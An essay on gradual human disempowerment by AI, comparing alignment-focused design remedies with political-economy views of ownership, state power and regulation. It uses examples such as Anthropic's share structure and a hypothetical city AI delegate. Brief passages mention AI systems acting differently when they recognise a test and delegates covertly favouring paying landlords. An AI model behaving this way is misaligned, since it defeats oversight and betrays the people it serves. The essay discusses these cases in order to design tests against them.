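Formal work can also expose a political choice. In an American dispute, the news organisation ProPublica showed that a risk score made errors at different rates for different groups, while the company that made the score defended it as equally accurate for each group. Mathematicians proved that in general no score can be fair in both senses. The proof did not settle which kind of fairness a court should want, but it gave judges and legislators a clearer question. This fourth omission comes mostly from careless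 use, although the framing makes it tempting. Anyone who defines success as a system that reliably does what people want needs a test for it, and some tests are much easier to write than others.

### Five abstraction traps

Selbst and colleagues ask why so much work on fair machine learning did little for fairness. They blame abstraction, the habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. Programmers can't work without abstraction, but Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of a whole social arrangement, such as a court, and not of the software inside it. They describe five mistakes designers make, which they call traps.

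| Trap | The mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that determines the outcome | A developer guarantees that a risk score is fair, but judges follow the score only some of the time. |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it does not fit | A company sells courts a program that it built to pick job applicants. |
| Formalism | Reducing a contested idea to a formula | Firing someone because of race is illegal and firing the same person for another reason may be legal, though the outcome is identical. |
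| Ripple effect | Forgetting that people will react to the tool | Defendants learn which answers on a questionnaire lower their score. |
| Solutionism | Never considering that the best remedy may not be technical | A court improves its bail software when it could release most non-violent defendants without bail. |

Kulveit and colleagues largely avoid the framing trap because the system they analyze is the whole of society. Narrower proposals are more exposed to it. Anthropic tested how well an agent knew its owner's taste in books, but what the owner ends up with also depends on the other side's agent and on what each side had at the start. Großmann similarly argues that a system can behave badly even when each of its parts behaves well. In one experiment Großmann cites, groups of AI agents achieved business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics, although all the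 models had received the same ethical training. Großmann admits that no study of this kind has started with agents known to be perfectly aligned, so the evidence is only suggestive.

The ripple effect could undermine some remedies for disempowerment, including AI delegates. Suppose a town asks residents about a planned data centre. In the past, perhaps 60 people would each have spent an evening writing a letter, and an official would have read them all. With delegates, 20,000 detailed objections arrive by the next morning. The official needs another AI system to summarise them, and can no longer take a letter as evidence that someone cared enough to write it. Großmann notes that many institutions rely on this sort of friction. Residents might well have less influence over the consultation even though more of them took part.

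Measuring human control can also change how organizations behave. If a law required people to make 80 percent of a company's major decisions, the company could hire a few people to click "approve" on whatever its AI recommends. Selbst and colleagues also warn that groups who already have power often use a new technology to strengthen their position. When two similar hospitals acquired CT scanners, radiologists and technicians brought the machines into their existing power struggle, competing over who would run them and interpret the results.

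To avoid solutionism, Selbst and colleagues suggest checking for the traps in reverse order, so that the first question is whether to build anything. Most of the design remedies for the imaginary welfare agency assumed it would use an AI system. The agency could also have simplified its eligibility rules so that fewer cases needed judgment, or hired more caseworkers. Any comparison with the AI system has to be fair, as Selbst and colleagues say, and the caseworkers' record on food aid was bad. Kulveit and colleagues assume the use of AI less than most, since some of their remedies would keep it out of certain roles.

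The technology writer Evgeny Morozov popularised the word "solutionism". In an extract from his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*, published by Policy Options, he says it means more than using a familiar tool on every problem (Maslow's hammer). Solutionists also "fix" things that were never problems. He thinks inefficiency and ambiguity are often virtues that look like faults. An official who takes three weeks to carry out a cruel order is inefficient, but Kulveit and colleagues would count that delay among the protections people are about to lose. Morozov also worries that a quick, cheap fix can reduce support for a slower and better reform, as when a university offers online courses in place of time with professors.

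Morozov insists he is not arguing for inaction, but his argument makes inaction easy to defend. People waiting for unemployment money during the pandemic would not have seen a hidden benefit in the delay. Researchers can investigate whether a particular delay protects or harms people before anyone uses automation to remove it.

### Power built into a design

All four complaints seem to assume that design and power are separate. Winner disagrees, arguing that a technical arrangement can itself determine who has authority over whom, sometimes for generations.

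Winner's most famous example is a poor one. He wrote that Robert Moses, who built New York's parkways, made the bridges over them too low for buses in order to keep poor and black people away from a public beach. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the story "turns out to be counterfactual". The tomato harvester is better evidence, and it doesn't depend on anyone having intended harm. Winner also mentions the historian David Noble's work on two kinds of automated machine tool. They used similar parts, but the choice between them greatly affected the balance of power between managers and workers.

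Suppose the welfare agency can choose between two AI systems that use the same model and make the same number of mistakes. The first shows claimants the reason for a decision, keeps paying them while they appeal, and lets caseworkers overrule it. The second stops payments immediately and counts every overruling against the caseworker who made it. Both would score the same on a test of accuracy, but claimants would have far more power under the first because of how engineers designed it.

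A designer who understands this can do much about the first and fourth omissions, and can make the second less harmful, by building systems that people can question and change. The third is harder to fix because the agency may prefer the system that saves it money. Winner thinks people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before they have spent money on it and built their habits around it. An agency signing its first contract for AI can still demand the right to overrule the system, but five years later, after dismissing its caseworkers, it may have nobody left to use that right.

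## What does the power framing miss?

In an animated film, a superintelligent yogurt offers to solve America's problems in exchange for a lease on Ohio. The government botches the yogurt's economic plan, catastrophe follows, and the yogurt ends up running the country. The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) suggests in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the yogurt represents the human elite that AI will bring to power, though most viewers would take it to be AI itself. Carvalho worries that people fixate on controlling AI and forget to ask "who controls those who control the AI".

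The power framing works best where somebody holds power, uses it deliberately and could hand it to somebody else, but those conditions may not last. Owners can lose control of what they own, and competition can do harm that nobody intended. A state strong enough to restrain AI companies may become a danger to its own citizens. A legislature can demand something that engineers don't know how to build.

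### Can owners stay in control?

Anyone who blames disempowerment on ownership has to assume that owners decide what AI does. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), AI researcher Beren Millidge doubts that owners will keep that control for long. Millidge was answering optimists who expect humanity to live off AI much as landlords live off rent.

His precedent is the landed aristocracy. In most societies before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held nearly all the capital and controlled politics. Factories and railways needed enormous investment, so the landowners seemed well placed to profit from them. Yet within a century or two they had become minor players at best, and in many countries this happened without violence. In a podcast interview, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the same point about the English aristocracy,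 who could see what was happening but mostly missed out on the new wealth.

Millidge thinks the old owners lost partly because they couldn't tell what the new economy was worth. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge a tenant farmer almost all of the surplus. He knew much less about what a factory on the same field would earn, so the industrialist kept most of the profit. The landlord also couldn't buy a share of everything, and even today, index funds miss most startups. Most of the growth came from new firms, and many of them funded their expansion from their own profits and didn't need his money.

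Fast growth makes missing out very costly. Suppose two people start with equal holdings, one growing by 2 percent a year and the other by 20 percent. After *t* years, the owner of the slower holding has this share of the total:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + (1.20 ÷ 1.02)ᵗ)

| Years | Slower holding | Faster holding | Slower owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 16% |
| 20 | 1.5 | 38.3 | 3.7% |
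| 30 | 1.8 | 237.4 | 0.8% |

After 30 years the slower owner is 81 percent richer than at the start and may feel that things are going well. The growth rates are only illustrations. He could have protected himself by putting a tenth of his wealth in the faster holding on the first day, which would have left him with nearly 10 percent of the total, but he would have had to know which holding to choose.

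The arithmetic does not show that humanity loses anything. When industrialists overtook the aristocracy, some people lost power to others, which is the kind of event political economists study. Humanity as a whole loses only if AI systems keep the gains or take over the decisions. Millidge assumes that independent AI agents will accumulate their own capital. Courts do not currently recognise software as an owner, so that would probably require a change in the law, such as recognising companies run by AI agents.

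Readers of the *LessWrong* version of the essay raised other objections. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, though another replied that this counts only the few families who kept their position. A third reader argued that if people could build AI that was both competitive and completely loyal, they would probably keep most of the capital. The old owners would be like aristocrats who had their own share of the industrialists and workers, all devoted to making them richer. If that is right, owners need alignment research to succeed in order to stay in control.

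An essay with the opposite title, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI that replaces labour will make existing powers "more effective and entrenched". The two essays conflict less than their titles do, because owners could gain a great deal of power over workers, who would have nothing left to bargain with, and still lose power to whoever or whatever runs the new companies.

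### Shares without votes

Owners were losing control of companies long before AI. In *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931), the economist Gardiner Means studied the 200 largest American corporations and found that ownership and control were "coming to lie less and less in the same hands". A shareholder with a thousandth of a company has little reason to study it closely, so its managers can usually do as they like. Means and the lawyer Adolf Berle made this argument famous in their 1932 book *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. Cheffins and Bank reviewed later challenges to the argument and found that American companies vary a great deal, but that the separation is still a sensible starting point.

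Means also described companies whose controllers relied on a "legal device", and Anthropic has recently adopted an elaborate one. Investors paid about $93.5 billion for shares in the company's public offering, which Anthropic (2026) closed on 20 November. They got almost no say in how it is run. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes who has what:

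- The public can buy Class A shares, which together never carry more than 49.9 percent of the vote.
- A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds a single Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the board.
- Business partners, including Amazon and Google, hold most of the Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

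Neither the Class F share nor the Class T share carries any right to profits. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and could give away 98 percent without losing their say over the Class F share. The public's votes would decide a matter only in unusual cases, such as when most of the founders could not agree. Having more than one class of stock is becoming common among companies going public in the United States. In 2025, 41 percent of them did, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

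This complicates efforts to change who owns AI. If the public fund that Bernie Sanders has proposed received half of Anthropic's stock as Class A shares, it would be entitled to an enormous amount of money, but the founders could still outvote it. Amazon and Google are in a similar position, so any influence they have over Anthropic must come from something other than votes, such as the computing power they sell.

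People who favour the power framing can reply that they care about control and used ownership only as shorthand for it. People wrote Anthropic's rules, and legislators could require different ones. The trust shows that a share can carry control without profits, so a law could give such a share to a public body or a citizens' panel. Berle and Means would probably have approved. Dalia Tsuk (2005) points out that corporate lawyers remember their book for separating ownership from control and forget that it also called attention to corporate power. Shibata, in *Berle and Means’ Joint-stock Corporation Thesis*, argues that the book's main purpose was to justify regulating giant corporations.

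This reply is right but incomplete, because a company under pressure from investors may try to undo such an arrangement. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted an observer who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask state attorneys general to reopen their 2025 agreement on its structure if that structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

A right to vote also doesn't guarantee that the voter understands what is going on. Millidge expects AI-run companies to be faster, more opaque and better at coordinating than today's, so people might lose practical control long before they lose legal ownership. Anthropic's founders could end up in much the same position as its shareholders, with a majority of the votes but no independent way to judge their systems' advice. Legislators can give the votes to other people, but those people would need tools for understanding AI just as much.

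### Harm that nobody chose

If the 100 people in the town from the earlier example each owned an equal share of its only company, they would probably vote to automate, since each would gain 4.5. Nobody would be exploiting anyone, and the people affected would have chosen the objective, as Kasy wants.

The next year, a rival in another town lets AI choose its suppliers and investments, and starts to undercut them. The townspeople can do the same or lose their customers. After several more rounds, they have voted for every step and the company pays them well, but they decide almost nothing.

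Kulveit and colleagues stress that disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. Companies oppose regulation to protect future profits, and states compete for military and economic advantage. Some people attached to an AI companion try to make such relationships more respectable. Replacing any one person involved would make little difference if the next person had the same incentives.

Some of the damage may come from private decisions that are hard to blame on anyone. A student who expects AI to do most translation by the time she graduates will sensibly study something else, and employers will stop training translators. With fewer good translators available, people turn to AI sooner, so her forecast comes true. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". Carvalho blames elites for much else but describes a similar process, in which people who have to compete with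 AI may put less effort into learning new skills and have fewer successful people to learn from. Breaking up a company that profits from selling translation software would not reverse the loss of translators.

Political philosophers have noticed that it is hard to blame particular owners for what a whole economy does. In *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, Cordelli (2026) lists several existing critiques of capitalism, including the critique that ownership lets some people control the labour of others, and then proposes an alternative. The phrase "rule of none" in her title would describe the town well.

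The obvious reply is that the law can change the rules firms compete under. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI has few equivalent costs. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year, including $10,000 in payroll taxes. An AI system that costs $45,000 will replace her, even though her work costs only $40,000 before tax. Legislators created that difference in tax and could remove it.

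But if the AI system's price later fell to $5,000, legislators would need a tax of nine times its price to save her job, and every firm would have a strong reason to evade it. Rules also work less well between countries, because no legislature can bind all the competitors. Legislators are still responsible for acting, but competition limits what they can achieve by identifying who profits.

### Were people ever in control?

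The economist Tyler Cowen is sceptical of the whole discussion. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a Marginal Revolution blog post about Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he calls their argument one of the smarter ones he has seen, but asks when humans were ever in control. He also expects AI to be fairly decentralised, with many human owners, since people were already copying the Chinese model DeepSeek for very little money.

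Cowen is right that nobody steers a civilisation. No one decided that people should move to cities or have fewer children. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument requires only that people have had influence. A king who needs soldiers can't treat them however he likes, even though they don't control him.

Cowen's forecast about ownership is a bigger problem for Kasy and Carvalho than for Kulveit and colleagues. If thousands of small companies owned the best AI, no small group could choose its objectives for everyone else. The evidence so far is mixed, because copying a released model costs far less than building the next one, as OpenAI's tens of billions of dollars in funding suggest. Even if Cowen is right, dispersed ownership would not solve the town's problem and could make it worse, since a thousand rivals would find it harder than three to agree to slow down.

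Carvalho also has an answer, because only one of the three dangers he describes, the concentration of the economy in a few AI companies, depends on those companies being safe from competition. Elites who could buy cheap robots and AI from many competing suppliers would still need workers and soldiers less, and so have less reason to pay for public education or tolerate elections.

Cowen's most interesting argument is that there is no reason to think AI systems would collude any better than people do. A single person has almost no bargaining power against a whole society united against her, with or without AI. Yet societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals, because their members don't collude enough. Cowen sees even less reason to expect collusion between American and Chinese AI systems, and he expects checks and balances to last.

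This works well against a story in which AI systems join forces against humanity, but less well against gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require AI systems to cooperate. Many people are safe today partly because others need them, or people like them, as workers, customers and recruits. If that stopped being true, they could lose out like workers in a declining industry, whose customers didn't coordinate to harm them.

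### When the state pays everyone

Many people who favour the power framing want the state to tax AI companies and share out the money. Such a state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and it would gain economic leverage over them because they would need its money. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, the remedy shifts the burden from the economy to the state.

Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 a year and pays $10,000 of it in tax. If she moves abroad in protest at a new law, the government loses $10,000 a year. Now suppose AI replaces her, and the government pays her $30,000 a year from its taxes on AI companies. If she leaves now, the government saves $30,000 a year. She can no longer put pressure on the government by threatening to leave, but it can put pressure on her by threatening to stop the payments.

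Everyone would then depend on the imaginary welfare agency. When it wrongly cuts off a family today, the parents may find work or get help from relatives with jobs. If it paid the whole population, a minister could make payments conditional on staying away from protests, and people who objected would have no wages to live on while they fought the decision.

Countries that live on oil revenue give some support to this worry. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with money to hand out can use it to keep the loyalty of the people they most need, such as the army and the social elite. Norway is the encouraging exception. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a forecast from another blog, No Set Gauge, whose best case is a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway, where AI would replace oil as the source of wealth and everybody would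 live well on the proceeds.

Norway shows that a state can share out a windfall and remain democratic. But it was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet tested whether a government would treat its citizens as well if it needed none of these things. Even in the optimistic forecast, people without a lot of capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world.

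Supporters of redistribution can answer that public bodies can be made accountable. A constitution could make the payment a right that courts enforce, and an independent fund could keep the money away from ministers. Citizens could also get votes in that fund, so that they would not be in the same position as Anthropic's public shareholders. Millidge expects people to keep their political power longer than their economic power, so voters may have time to set this up.

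These safeguards are much better than a payment that depends on a minister's goodwill, but they need somebody to uphold them. In Carvalho's scenario, AI companies merge with the security services and become powerful enough to cut off a whole country, much as a national strike would. A judge's order to resume the payments would have no effect unless officials carried it out, or AI systems were built to obey the law even when a minister told them not to.

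### Rules that engineers have to build

Suppose a legislature does act and requires the welfare agency's AI system to treat claimants "fairly". A programmer has to turn this word into something the system can calculate. "Fairly" could mean wrongly denying the same percentage of eligible families in every county, or making the fewest mistakes about the families who would suffer most.

In *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020) point out that ethicists know justice is complicated and political scientists know people disagree about it, yet engineers have to choose some measure of it before they can build anything. Schiff and colleagues criticise engineers for defining such ideas too narrowly, but think social scientists' frameworks are often "unhelpfully complex and vague". Some social scientists also propose changes, such as restructuring capitalism,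 that no engineer could carry out.

Their paper examines why so many companies' ethical principles had so little effect. By 2019 more than 20 firms had published frameworks or principles, such as Google's "Be socially beneficial". One reason is that no one is clearly responsible for applying the principles. Engineers are responsible for product quality and managers for revenue, while an ethicist may give advice without any real say in decisions. A law that places a duty on "the company" can have the same problem unless it specifies who has to do what.

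Schiff and colleagues see a company as a set of coalitions whose members want different things, so they also object to treating it as one actor with one motive. People who look for powerful beneficiaries can easily miss these differences. A programmer at the welfare agency may want to fix wrongful denials as much as the claimants do, and could be a valuable ally.

Their complaint about social scientists rests on examples, and they did not measure how common the fault is. It also poorly fits some recent legal work, such as Arbel and colleagues' quite specific proposal that AI agents carry digital keys. But specific proposals depend on engineering even more than vague ones do. If agents could steal one another's keys, for example, a court would blame the wrong company.

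The power framing's remedies for the agency included the right to a human decision. The agency could nominally comply by giving one official 400 cases in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. To find out whether officials were really reviewing the cases, an inspector would need records of how long each review took and how often officials changed the result. A subpoena cannot produce records that the system never kept, or an explanation that nobody on staff can give, as with Arkansas's home-care algorithm.

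Lawyers can reasonably defend vague duties. Courts have long required drivers and doctors to take "reasonable care", and judges work out what that means as new cases arise. A precise rule would soon be out of date, and a vague one lets people who have been harmed argue about what it should cover. However, doctors can interpret the phrase when they meet an unusual patient, while the agency's programmer has to settle much of its meaning in advance. If she does this privately, she makes a political choice for everyone, which supporters of the power framing wanted to prevent.

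Schiff and colleagues recommend impact assessments that involve the people affected and that developers repeat as they learn more. The welfare agency could, for example, publish its measure of fairness before the system decides any real claims. Claimants could then challenge the measure itself without waiting until enough families had lost their benefits to show a court that something was wrong.

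## Can researchers learn to use both framings?

The programmer who has to decide what "fairly" means for the welfare agency could use advice from someone who knows how claimants lose out, and it would help the lawyer who drafts the rule to talk to someone who knows what the software can record. It is less clear how much of each other's work they have to understand. A few shared terms might be enough, or one of them might have to learn a good part of the other's field.

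### Cooperating without a shared theory

The historian Peter Galison thought that shared terms could do much to help different groups of researchers work together. His *Image and Logic* (1997) describes how theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in physics collaborate in "trading zones". The idea comes from anthropology, where it describes how peoples with very different beliefs exchange goods, often in a pidgin, a simplified language they develop for the purpose. At MIT's radar laboratory during the Second World War, physicists learned to express their theory of electromagnetic fields as simple circuits, which radio engineers knew how to work with, so the engineers did not have to learn the theory.

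An alignment researcher and a labour lawyer could work together on a log of every AI decision that an official overrules. The researcher wants the log to find errors, and the lawyer wants it as evidence in court. They can agree on what it should contain without agreeing on what disempowerment is. But a shared vocabulary won't settle whether to keep those officials once the AI is more accurate than they are.

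The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans described a more demanding skill, "interactional expertise", which means being fluent in the language of a field without being able to do its work. In 2006, after studying gravitational-wave physicists for more than 30 years, Collins answered the same questions as one of them. Nine other physicists in the field compared the answers without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which were the physicist's, and two picked Collins's. A political economist with this kind of fluency could question an AI company about how it trains its models and notice an evasive answer. Thirty years is a discouragingly long time, although nobody tested whether Collins could have passed earlier.

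### Agre's way out of AI

Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate in AI at MIT in 1988 and later became a social scientist, hoped researchers would keep building AI systems while using history and philosophy to question the assumptions behind them. He called this critical technical practice. Masis (2025) explains in *Making AI Philosophical Again* that Agre saw AI as a mathematical kind of philosophy, shaped by metaphors that could have been different if history had gone differently.

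Agre (1997) describes how hard he found it to think this way. He arrived at graduate school knowing little besides mathematics and computers. When he realised this, he took a year off to travel and read, but it did not solve the problem. He was so used to AI's formal methods that he read every text as a description of how some mechanism works, and many philosophers made no sense when he read them that way. His difficulty is closer to trained incapacity than anything in the experiments on managers, because the managers named more kinds of problem as soon as researchers encouraged them to, while Agre tried hard to see things differently and could not.

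Several things eventually helped Agre. For a couple of years he wrote down small episodes from daily life in great detail, such as cutlery sliding towards the waste disposal unit while he washed the dishes. The more he noticed, the less his life resembled what he had learned about planning in AI. He also stopped translating philosophers into mechanisms and tried to learn their language. His breakthrough came from reading Michel Foucault, whose book on the history of ideas was structured enough for someone with Agre's habits to follow. Teachers could therefore start engineers with a formal version of the power framing, such as Kasy's, which they may find easier than a history of labour law.

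Agre's colleagues thought that if his philosophical ideas were any good, he should use them to write better programs. He helped a fellow student, David Chapman, with Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising instead of following a plan. Other researchers cited it widely, and Agre suspected this was partly because the American military had become interested in battlefield robots. The technique became one accepted approach within AI, but he had hoped for a revolution. He later saw that Pengi was still built on some of the old assumptions, such as a bird's-eye view of its world.

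He concluded that nobody can simply step outside a discipline. He advised critics to judge a technical project by how seriously its researchers deal with its difficulties, even if the critics think its assumptions are wrong. By then he doubted that he would continue with this kind of work. His account is one man's memory, written after he left the field, so it may make AI look narrower than it was. Still, few people who want to learn a second framing will try as hard as he did.

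### What ethics teaching changes

Universities have tried a gentler approach, adding short ethics modules to ordinary computing courses. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarises several evaluations at the University of Toronto. After two modules in an early programming course, students were more interested in ethics and more confident about raising ethical issues. A later study suggested that a few modules spread over a degree may be enough. Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) note in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* that students' scores fell between semesters and recovered after another module, so the effect needs reinforcing.

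Critics of the design framing may want to increase something other than confidence. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed 464 computing students and professionals. People who had taken a course in computing ethics or professionalism were more confident about handling ethical issues, with a standardised coefficient of 0.30 (0 would mean no association). They also leaned somewhat more towards "techno-solutionism" (0.17), which the researchers measured with statements such as the claim that computing can solve any problem given enough resources. The association between taking a course and valuing the views of marginalised groups was too weak to distinguish from chance (0.08).

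Padiyath and colleagues questioned people only once, so the courses may not have caused this pattern. People who are optimistic about technology may be more likely to take such courses. If the courses did cause it, they may be making people more confident in using the design framing.

Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. All came from schools that teach some AI ethics. Respondents ranked ethical concerns last of six considerations, with an average rank of 5.01, and pay first, with 2.31. Some had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them. When told of this link, only 55 percent said they were now less likely to apply.

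Some students explained why they need not do anything by saying that somebody else would take the job, others by saying that every large company does such things or that legislators ought to act. These are claims about competition and law, so some students were already using parts of the power framing. They may have been right, since a graduate who badly needs work cannot do much about a company's conduct. The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it cannot show whether the teaching had any effect.

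Ethics is also a different subject from political economy, and even the lasting effects of teaching ethics are uncertain. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) notes that its authors know of no one who has tested whether students taught ethics in theory courses use it in later technical courses.

### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

Erik Fisher, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, sends social scientists into laboratories. In his method, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), a social scientist spends 12 weeks with a research group and regularly talks with its members about decisions they are about to make. They discuss the goal of each decision, other considerations, the alternatives and their possible outcomes. In 2009 the project won a $540,000 grant for 20 such studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, according to CSPO's *Socio-Technical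 Integration Research (STIR)*.

According to the project's own summary of *sociotechnical integration research*, studies in more than two dozen laboratories demonstrated that scientists can become more aware of the social side of their work and can change their practices and research directions. One scientist thought the method could be part of "each and every Ph.D. project", according to the outcomes report on Grantome, a database of research grants.

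However, these judgments come from the people who ran the project and the scientists who took part. More recent evidence is limited. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, published in 2026, followed five early-career researchers through 12 weekly exercises, which is too few people to show how often the method works. Such conversations are also limited in what they can change, since a scientist can choose a safer material after talking to a sociologist but usually can't choose who owns the patent.

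### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps opposed experts just need to argue for longer. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out what would settle their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), by Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes one from spring 2023. It brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of prediction. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

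| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

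Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the discussion. Participants also looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but even one of the best would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

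The last row comes closest to gradual disempowerment. Both groups expected AI to displace humans eventually, but one group expected it about 400 years later than the other. Someone who expects it in 2450 has little reason to hurry with either safety research or new ownership laws.

The forecasts are now out of date, and the participants were arguing about how likely a catastrophe was, not whether to blame design or ownership. But the finding that people can understand an argument well without accepting it is still useful, because understanding may be enough for using both framings. A political economist, for example, can ask for tests of an AI system's hidden faults while still believing that its owner is the bigger problem.

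Researchers in other fields report more change in their beliefs. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had worked on 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34 percent said they had updated their beliefs, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. One remarked that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". Nobody from an abandoned project replied, so these figures probably overstate how often participants update their beliefs.

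Most of these scholars had designed a study with their opponents and seen the results, while the forecasters had to argue about events decades away, which may explain part of the difference. If so, engineers and social scientists might learn more from testing a particular system together than from debating the future of humanity.

### Questions for an AI delegate

Suppose a city plans to give each of its 200,000 residents an AI delegate that would bargain with landlords and appeal against benefit decisions. A private company would operate the delegates under contract. A joint team of engineers and social scientists could ask the same four questions about the plan using both framings.

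| Question | Design framing | Power framing |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change its objective? | Can anyone do so without leaving a record? | Whose consent does a change need? |
| Who pays for its computing? | How much worse does it perform on a smaller budget? | Does whoever pays gain when it performs worse? |
| What happens if its operator defects? | Can residents move their data to another system? | Who can penalise the company, and who helps residents in the meantime? |
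| How can anyone test its loyalty? | What measurement would reveal disloyalty? | Who has the right to run the test? |

A resident tells her delegate what she wants, but the company writes the delegate's standing instructions. If the company changes "get the best result" to "reach a reasonable settlement", a tenant who would have recovered $500 of her deposit might get only $300. Engineers can keep a permanent record of every change, but the record does little good unless somebody can object. The contract could therefore require a panel of residents to approve each change. The panel would need an engineer to explain what the change does.

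The instructions would matter even more if the delegate screened messages. The AI scientist Yann LeCun, one of the podcast guests Koçak and colleagues studied, expects personal assistants to block persuasion by hostile AI systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Whoever controlled that filter could also use it to block messages from a tenants' union.

Computing for the delegates would cost the city $12 million a year, at $5 a month each. The city also pays for the benefits they win. If halving the computing budget made the delegates lose $10 million worth of valid appeals, the city would save $6 million on computing and $10 million on benefits. Engineers can measure the drop in performance, but they need the power framing to see why the city might welcome it. Residents might not complain, since the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's trial didn't notice their losses. A law could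 set a minimum standard of performance and fund the delegates separately from the benefits budget.

**Defection.** The company might secretly accept money from landlords for settling disputes quickly. The city could cancel the contract, but thousands of residents would then lose their delegates in the middle of a dispute. To make leaving practical, engineers would have to store each resident's instructions and case files in a format that other systems can read. Lawyers would have to give residents a right to those files and pause their deadlines during the move. The city would also need to keep some human advisers.

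**The loyalty test.** Inspectors could invent tenants with identical claims and have the delegates bargain with simulated landlords, changing only whether the landlord is one of the company's clients. Suppose the delegates recover $45 less from clients on average, and that individual results have a standard deviation of $100. With *n* cases in each group, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how far it varies by chance, is:

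standard error = 100 × √(2/*n*)

With 10 cases in each group, the standard error is about $45, so the gap could easily be luck. With 400 in each, it is about $7, and luck alone would be very unlikely to produce the gap. No single tenant has 800 deposit disputes, so only an organisation with access to the system could run the test. It would also need the right to test without warning, because a system could behave differently if it recognised the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

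To avoid solutionism, the team should first ask whether the city needs delegates at all.

### The costs of working together

Shared words can hide a disagreement. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) warn that "misalignment" can be a euphemism, for example when a biased automated decision makes someone lose a job. If the joint team recommends that delegates be "aligned with residents", the engineers may mean that the software follows residents' instructions, while the political economists may mean that residents control the company. Both groups could sign the recommendation and not notice the difference until the company changes the instructions. The team could write down what it still disagrees about, as some scholars in the study by Isch and colleagues did in their joint papers.

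A project can also include a second field without letting it influence the work. A company may invite a sociologist to write about social effects after its engineers have settled the design, and a political economist may add an equation that does nothing for the argument. Papers can also combine both fields' concerns without discussing either side's arguments, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. A practical check is whether the less powerful partner has ever changed a decision. If the residents' panel approves every change within a day, it is probably there for show.

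The loss of independent checks is harder to notice because it can grow out of good relations. A social scientist in a laboratory depends on the people there for access and may hesitate to publish something that would end it. The outcomes report on Grantome recommends "non-prescriptive" conversations, which probably help make the visitors welcome. But a visitor who never tells anyone what to do would find it hard to say that a project should stop. Similarly, inspectors who helped design the delegate's loyalty test may be slow to see how the company could cheat on it. The city would do better to hire a separate team to attack the system, one that had no part in building it and has no prospect of winning the next contract.
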